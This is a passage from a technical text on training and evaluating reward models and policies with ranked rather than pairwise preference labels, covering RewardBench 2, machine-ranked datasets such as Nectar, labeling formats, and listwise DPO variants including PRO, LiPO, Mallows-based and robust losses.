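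They also fixed the total number of comparisons, using a simulated labeler that made Bradley-Terry errors and a sorting algorithm that chose which pairs to compare. More responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of best-of-N results, but when the total was small, the added benefit shrank quickly as lists grew longer. PPO showed no significant gain. Counting comparisons ignores the time labelers save by reading each prompt only once, so longer lists might do somewhat better with human labelers, unless fatigue cancels the saving.

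These findings apply to test sets. A few responses to the same prompt can show whether a reward model orders them correctly, but training must also improve how the model judges responses to new prompts. The best way to divide the budget could therefore differ between testing and training.

The quality of the test responses also mattered. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a weak response for best-of-N, and on pairs of a strong and a middling response for PPO. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO pushing the policy further, which produces more high-scoring responses, so the reward model must be reliable among those. A test set that pairs only the first-ranked response with the last would not measure that reliability.

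Reward models are now often tested on picking the best of four responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, each prompt comes with one acceptable response and three unacceptable ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the acceptable one highest. Guessing is right 25% of the time, rather than 50% as with pairs, which leaves a wider range of scores for telling reward models apart.

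Scores on this format look low next to pairwise accuracy. If errors follow the Plackett-Luce model and the three wrong responses are equally bad, a reward model that beats each of them 90% of the time passes only 75% of the tests. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The drop comes partly from the format and partly from harder material. The training data also doesn't have to use the same format as the test. The top model in Malik and colleagues' results, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, was trained on pairs.

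The sixth area tests ties, such as a prompt that asks for a color of the rainbow and so has seven right answers. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups should be wider than the spread among the right answers. Requiring labelers to rank equally good answers could teach a reward model the kind of arbitrary preference that this test penalizes.

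Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. It predicted performance after reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models and found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, as long as the reward model suited the policy. Policies did much worse when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, even if its benchmark score was high. A label format that makes a reward model a few points more accurate could therefore help when the model selects among finished responses but make no visible difference after reinforcement learning.

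## Machine-ranked lists and training a policy on them directly

Language models don't get tired, and having one read another response costs little, so they now supply much of the ranked data behind recent listwise training methods. However, their rankings can depend on the order in which the responses appear and can change when the developer repeats the request. Many developers also skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the rankings, which requires a listwise version of DPO.

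### Three ways to get a ranking from a model

The simplest way to have a model rank responses is to put them all in one prompt and ask for their order. The developer can also ask about two responses at a time and sort the full set by the model's answers, or have the model grade each response alone and sort by grade. These methods use very different numbers of tokens. The table assumes a prompt of 100 tokens and seven responses of 300 tokens each, and doesn't count the instructions.

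| Method | Calls to the model | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| All seven in one prompt | 1 | 2,200 |
| Separate grades | 7 | 2,800 |
| Pairs, chosen by an efficient sort | up to 13 | 9,100 |
| All pairs, once each | 21 | 14,700 |
| All pairs, in both orders | 42 | 29,400 |

Ranking all the responses in one call uses the fewest tokens but is the most exposed to order bias. When GPT-4 ranked seven responses at a time for Nectar, a 2023 dataset, it tended to favor the first and second ones, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. A developer can have a pair judged in both orders and average the results, but seven responses have 5,040 possible orders. Rotating the list until each response has appeared once in every position takes seven calls and 15,400 tokens, slightly more tokens than judging every pair once. Rotation cancels a fixed bonus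 for a position, but most responses still follow the same neighbor each time.

Grading each response separately avoids order bias but produces ties. If a model used ten grades equally often, only 6% of lists of seven would have no tie, and real models tend to use some grades more than others. Pair judgments can form cycles, and an efficient sort misses them because it skips any comparison whose result seems to follow from earlier ones.

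### Nectar and Starling

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists Nectar among the first large datasets to go beyond pairs. Nectar has 183,000 prompts, more than five times as many as were used to train InstructGPT's reward model. Each prompt has seven responses, drawn from models ranging from GPT-4 down to Llama 2 7B. Seven responses make 21 pairs per prompt, or 3.8 million pairs across the dataset.

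The researchers used Nectar to train Starling-7B, a small chat model, by reinforcement learning. Two of them, Zhu and Jiao, had also worked on the theoretical comparison of pairwise and K-wise losses. In *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*, Zhu, Frick and colleagues report a score of 8.09 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded out of 10, higher than every model of the time except OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. But GPT-4 graded both the test and the training data, so a policy that had learned GPT-4's preferences would score well whether or not people shared them. The dataset, reward training and policy tuning were also all new, so the score doesn't show how much the rankings contributed. Nexusflow's *Starling-LM-7B-beta* describes a successor that used a 34-billion-parameter reward model and a newer starting model and scored 8.12.

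Machine labels are easy to mistake for human ones. *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, trained on Nectar's machine-ranked responses but described them as human-labeled.

GPT-4's rankings were also often inconsistent when Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, had it rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times. Policies trained only on the consistently ranked prompts did better on chat tests in six languages than policies trained on all the prompts. The filter requires five rankings per prompt and discards some prompts. It also can't detect a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time, such as preferring a confident wrong answer.

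### Which format gives the best labels

Two recent studies compared formats, and they disagree about whether a model should see responses side by side.

He and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B score four responses per prompt, either one or two at a time, averaging the scores for each pair over both orders. They then trained policies by DPO on equal numbers of pairs built from the scores. Policies trained on the separate scores averaged 43.5 across five benchmarks, against 41.5 for those trained on the side-by-side scores and 34.0 before training. Adding detailed guidelines and requiring an explanation lowered the side-by-side average to 40.3. He and colleagues suspect that showing two responses at once overloads the model's context.

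In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied search results in lists of up to ten documents. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model label about 2.6 million query-document pairs in several formats. The first two columns below show the labeling time on eight processors and the labels' rank correlation with human grades. The last column shows the quality of a search model trained on the labels, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

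| Format | Hours | Correlation with people | Trained search model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document at a time, graded | 52.0 | 0.265 | 0.864 |
| Whole list, each document graded | 7.6 | 0.302 | 0.882 |
| Whole list, put in order | 6.9 | 0.253 | 0.863 to 0.866 |

Processing the whole list at once cut the time by about 85%, probably in part because separate calls repeat the instructions for every document. It also improved the labels, but only if the model gave grades. Asking the model directly for an order gave the lowest agreement with people. The correlations are low partly because Yu and colleagues calculated them only on documents that people had graded above 2 out of 4, so the model had to tell good results from very good ones. They also kept the documents in the search engine's order, which was already good, so a bias toward the top of the list might have made the labels look better.

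The two figures in the last cell come from training on the same rankings with a listwise loss (0.863) and with a loss over all the implied pairs (0.866). Splitting the rankings into pairs made little difference for this purpose.

Search documents and chat answers differ enough that both studies could be right. Neither tested every format, since He and colleagues tried no lists longer than two and Yu and colleagues tried no pairs. Both groups advise developers who want a ranking to ask for grades and then sort by them. However, the best format may depend on the model and the question, since GPT-3.5 matched human judgments of emotion in tweets better with best-worst choices than with ratings.

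He and colleagues also found that a judge's benchmark score poorly predicts how useful its labels are for training. A dedicated reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.0, yet policies trained on Llama's labels were 1.4 points better on average.

### Ranking images for a robot

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested machine rankings outside text by training a simulated robot arm. After each practice attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model that takes images as well as words, ranked randomly chosen images from past attempts by how close the arm was to finishing its task. They trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the arm's policy.

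Every method in the table made four queries per round, or 728 in total. The split rankings used the Bradley-Terry loss. The figures are the percentages of successful attempts after training, averaged over five runs.

| Labels and loss | Open drawer | Close door | Press button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| Rankings of three, Plackett-Luce | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Rankings of three, split | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
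| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Rankings of four, split | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rankings of five, split | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |

A four-way ranking implies six pairs, so the runs with four-way rankings had six times as many comparisons to learn from as the runs with pairs. On average they did at most about five points better, which is well within the noise, since the standard errors for single tasks ran as high as 22 points. Katkuri and colleagues stress that on each task at least one list length was competitive with the other methods. But picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results overstates how well rankings perform.

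The comparison of losses is cleaner because both started from the same kind of ranking. Only one of nine matched comparisons looked significant. In that one, which used the button-pressing task and rankings of five, Plackett-Luce reached 26% and splitting the rankings into pairs reached 7%. Correcting for the nine tests raised its p-value from 0.045 to 0.405.

The researchers also tried a single three-way ranking per round on the drawer task, which took 182 queries instead of 728. The average success rate was 49% with Plackett-Luce and 89% with pairs at the full budget. Some runs succeeded at least 80% of the time and one failed completely, so even this gap was not statistically significant with five runs.

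### DPO and its listwise form

The derivation of DPO starts from the formula for the ideal policy in RLHF, now written with the sum $Z(x)$ that turns the responses' weights into probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}.$$

The sum runs over every text the model could possibly write, so nobody can compute $Z(x)$. Solving for the reward gives

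$$r(x,y) = g(y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad \text{where } g(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The quantity $g(y)$ is easy to compute. It measures how much more likely the response has become since training began. The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels in the gap between two rewards. The Bradley-Terry loss therefore becomes

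$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(g(y_{\text{winner}}) - g(y_{\text{loser}})\right).$$

This is DPO. The policy serves as its own reward model, with $g$ as the score.

The same step works for a ranking. In the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that response $k$ wins its stage is

$$\frac{e^{g_k + \beta \log Z(x)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{g_j + \beta \log Z(x)}} = \frac{Z(x)^{\beta}\, e^{g_k}}{Z(x)^{\beta} \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{g_j}} = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{g_j}}.$$

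The unknown factor is the same above and below the line at every stage, because all the responses answer one prompt. It would not cancel if the list mixed responses to different prompts. Adding up the stages gives the listwise DPO loss, which Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write in an equivalent form:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left[\log \sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{g_j} - g_k\right].$$

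With two responses, this is ordinary DPO. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) points out that the original DPO paper already sketched a Plackett-Luce version in an appendix.

Suppose a labeler ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every score $g$ is zero and the loss is 1.792. If the policy then doubles A's probability, leaves B's unchanged and halves C's, the scores become 0.069, 0 and −0.069, and the loss falls only to 1.690. To open a score gap of 1 between two responses, the policy has to change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes to each token's probability can produce a factor this large, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens.

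The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so it would stay the same if the policy made all three responses ten times less likely. Some listwise methods therefore add a term that rewards the policy for imitating the top-ranked response.

### What PRO, LiPO and K-order optimization weight

The plain listwise loss uses only the order of the responses. Several methods change how much each part of the order counts.

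*Preference Ranking Optimization* (PRO), by Song, Yu and colleagues, keeps the sequence of Plackett-Luce choices but weights the competitors by quality. At each stage, it compares the chosen response with those ranked below it, using a reward model to measure each gap in quality. The larger the gap, the more strongly training pushes the lower-ranked response down. PRO uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the score, with no reference model, and adds an imitation term for the top response.

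LiPO, by Liu, Qin and colleagues, borrows ranking methods from search engines. Its best-known version splits the list into pairs and weights each pair separately. A pair gets a large weight if its two responses have very different quality labels and swapping them would change the upper part of the policy's current ranking. Two mediocre responses near the bottom get almost no weight, even if the policy ranks them in the wrong order.

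*K-order Ranking Preference Optimization* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) stops the Plackett-Luce product after the top few places, so the order of the rest has no effect. K here is the number of places that count, not the length of the list, and it can vary from query to query. The method is meant for language models that rank items for search or recommendations, where users rarely look far down the list.

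PRO, LiPO and K-order optimization are all designed to keep the least informative comparisons from dominating training. PRO and LiPO need a quality score for each response, which a machine judge can easily provide but a human ranking doesn't contain. K-order optimization needs only the order of the responses.

### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng made one of the broadest comparisons of these losses in October 2025. Their framework, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, substitutes DPO's score $g$ for the reward in any suitable model of how people choose from a list. They tried a Plackett-Luce loss and one based on their variant of the Mallows model.

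Under the Mallows variant, the chance of picking a response depends only on how many better ones are in the list. Each better response multiplies the chance by $\phi$. With five responses and $\phi = 0.5$, the best one wins 51.6% of the time, the second 25.8% and the last 3.2%, however large or small the differences in quality are. For a ranking of the top two out of five, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ as the scores of those two and $g_3$ to $g_5$ as the rest, the loss is

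$$-\log \phi(x)\left[4\,\sigma(g_2 - g_1) + \sigma(g_3 - g_2) + \sigma(g_4 - g_2) + \sigma(g_5 - g_2)\right].$$

The penalty for putting the top two in the wrong order is thus up to four times as large as the penalty for putting one of the others above second place. The factor $-\log \phi(x)$ gives more weight to prompts on which the preferences seem clear. Tang and Feng estimate it from the policy's uncertainty.

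Unlike DPO, this loss also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy. If the policy scores the loser 4 higher than the winner, the strength of DPO's update is 0.98, nearly its maximum. For a single term of the Mallows loss, it is 0.018, compared with 0.25 when the scores are equal. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it also limits how much the policy learns from correct ones.

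Tang and Feng had the starting model write five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and ranked the responses by their scores from a Skywork reward model. They then used two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, to measure how often an AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the trained policy's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the length of the answers. The table shows win rates in percent for Llama-3-8B.

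| Loss | Label | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard (95% interval) | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 (21.9–25.4) | |
| DPO | best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 (30.6–34.7) | 1.5 |
| DPO | all pairs from top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 (27.3–31.5) | 11.5 |
| Plackett-Luce | best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 (33.6–37.4) | 3.5 |
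| Plackett-Luce | top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 (33.2–38.2) | 3.5 |
| Mallows | best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 (34.3–38.6) | 1.5 |
| Mallows | best of five | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 (34.6–37.9) | 3.5 |
| Mallows | top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 (35.0–39.4) | 3.5 |

The Mallows top-two loss had the highest raw win rate, 12.8 points above DPO's and 1.8 above the Mallows best-of-five loss's. Its lead over DPO fell to 0.7 points after controlling for length. The standard errors of the two length-controlled rates are 0.26 and 0.35, so their 95% intervals overlap. SimPO, a variant of DPO that also trains on single pairs, had the highest length-controlled rate, at 44.2%.

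More of the raw gain came from the loss than from the longer list. Switching from DPO to the Mallows loss on the same best-and-worst pairs raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points, and using the top two of five responses instead of those pairs added another 4.3. With the Plackett-Luce loss, labeling the second-best response as well as the best brought no improvement.

The choice of judge mattered too. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, DPO scored 25.9% and the Mallows top-two loss scored 25.8%. Results on other starting models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate, 58.0% against 55.6%. On Mistral-7B, the Mallows loss led 29.6% to 23.3%, but the two were level on Arena-Hard.

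The 33.0% for DPO on all pairs may have causes other than splitting the ranking. A top-two ranking of five responses implies seven pairs, some of them close calls, while the ordinary DPO run used a single pair with the widest possible gap. Training on the seven pairs took 7.7 times as long, which suggests that the run processed each pair separately and repeated the same responses. Such repetition probably caused the overfitting in InstructGPT's reward model. A fair test would keep the seven pairs in one update, as Ouyang and colleagues learned to do, and compare that with a listwise loss on the same five responses.

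Tang and Feng also varied how many places to rank out of five, using the Mallows loss:

| Places ranked | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| 4 (full ranking) | 39.9 | 37.4 |

Ranking more than two responses brought no clear gain. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to tell apart and add noise. If so, developers who use human labelers could save time by not ranking those places. But the experiment used a reward model instead of human labelers. The model had already scored all five responses, so ranking them all took no extra labeling, and the model's errors in the lower places may differ from a person's.

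Tang and Feng report that the Mallows top-two loss matched full-data DPO with about 40% of the data. This saves almost no training time, because each prompt involves five responses instead of two. It does reduce the number of prompts to label, which could be a real saving because DPO's best-and-worst pairs also require someone to judge all five responses.

### Keeping only the best and the worst response

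The pairs in Tang and Feng's DPO run follow a common practice. A developer samples several responses, scores them with a reward model, and trains on the highest and the lowest. This discards the middle responses, but they took little compute to generate.

The main argument for pairing the best response with the worst is that a wide gap in scores makes the label more reliable. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average, about twice the 1.13 between two random responses. Using one pair per prompt also keeps training short, avoids repetition and works with ordinary DPO software.

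However, part of the gap is scoring error, because the top response is often one that the reward model overrated. If half of the variation in scores is error, so is half of the average gap between the chosen extremes. The pairs can also be too easy, which may be why He and colleagues got their worst policies from the widest gaps. Training only on first against last also exaggerates how far apart the other responses are, as it does with a reward model.

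Another risk arises when a list mixes responses from different models, as Nectar's do. The best response will then often come from the strongest model and the worst from the weakest, and the policy may learn which model wrote a response instead of how good it is. In an extreme test of this, He and colleagues paired responses from the policy's own starting model with responses from other models. When either source could win, the trained policy averaged 29.4 over three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the policy's own responses always won, and to 15.9 when they always lost. A developer with mixed lists should check how often each source wins before discarding the middle-ranked responses.

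### Training on rankings with wrong labels

Wu and colleagues assume that some rankings are wrong and build this into the loss. They mix the listwise DPO loss for the given ranking with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

$$\text{robust loss} = (1-\rho)\,\text{loss(given ranking)} + \rho\,\text{loss(worst ranking)}.$$

The number $\rho$ sets how much to distrust the labels. Wu and colleagues prove that the worst of all possible rankings is always the reverse of the policy's current ranking, so sorting the scores is enough to find it.

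Suppose the policy's scores for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the label ranks them in that order. The ordinary loss is 0.721, and the loss for the reverse order is 3.721. With $\rho = 0.1$, the robust loss is $0.9 \times 0.721 + 0.1 \times 3.721 = 1.021$. The upward push on A drops from 0.335 to 0.162, and the downward push on C drops from 0.359 to 0.232. In effect, the method keeps the policy from becoming overconfident in rankings its scores already match.

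To test it, Wu and colleagues damaged the training rankings of UltraFeedback's four-response lists by either swapping the two neighbors with the closest grades or moving a lower-ranked response to first place. They then used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the trained model ranked held-out lists with intact labels. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training labels | DPO on pairs | Listwise DPO | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ | Robust, $\rho = 0.10$ |
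|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close neighbors swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong first place in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong first place in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Swapping close neighbors did little harm, even when it was done in every list. This is reassuring because judges are most likely to err on close calls. Putting the wrong response first did much more harm. The robust loss with $\rho = 0.05$ helped most when every first place was wrong, but no developer would knowingly train on such data. At more plausible error rates it gained less than 0.01, and $\rho = 0.10$ was worse than no correction in every row.

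Listwise DPO beat pairwise DPO in all four rows. But it was trained on four responses per prompt and pairwise DPO on only two, so the advantage may come from the extra responses as much as from the loss. On the smaller Qwen3-0.6B with undamaged labels, pairwise DPO scored higher, at 0.298 to 0.288.

In a second experiment, the policy generated new responses during training and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. Without the robust correction, Qwen3-8B won 23.8% of these comparisons when trained on lists of four and 25.0% when trained on pairs. With the correction at $\rho = 0.05$, it won 28.9% and 27.7%. The correction helped both formats, while using four responses instead of two lowered the win rate by 1.2 points without the correction and raised it by 1.2 points with it.
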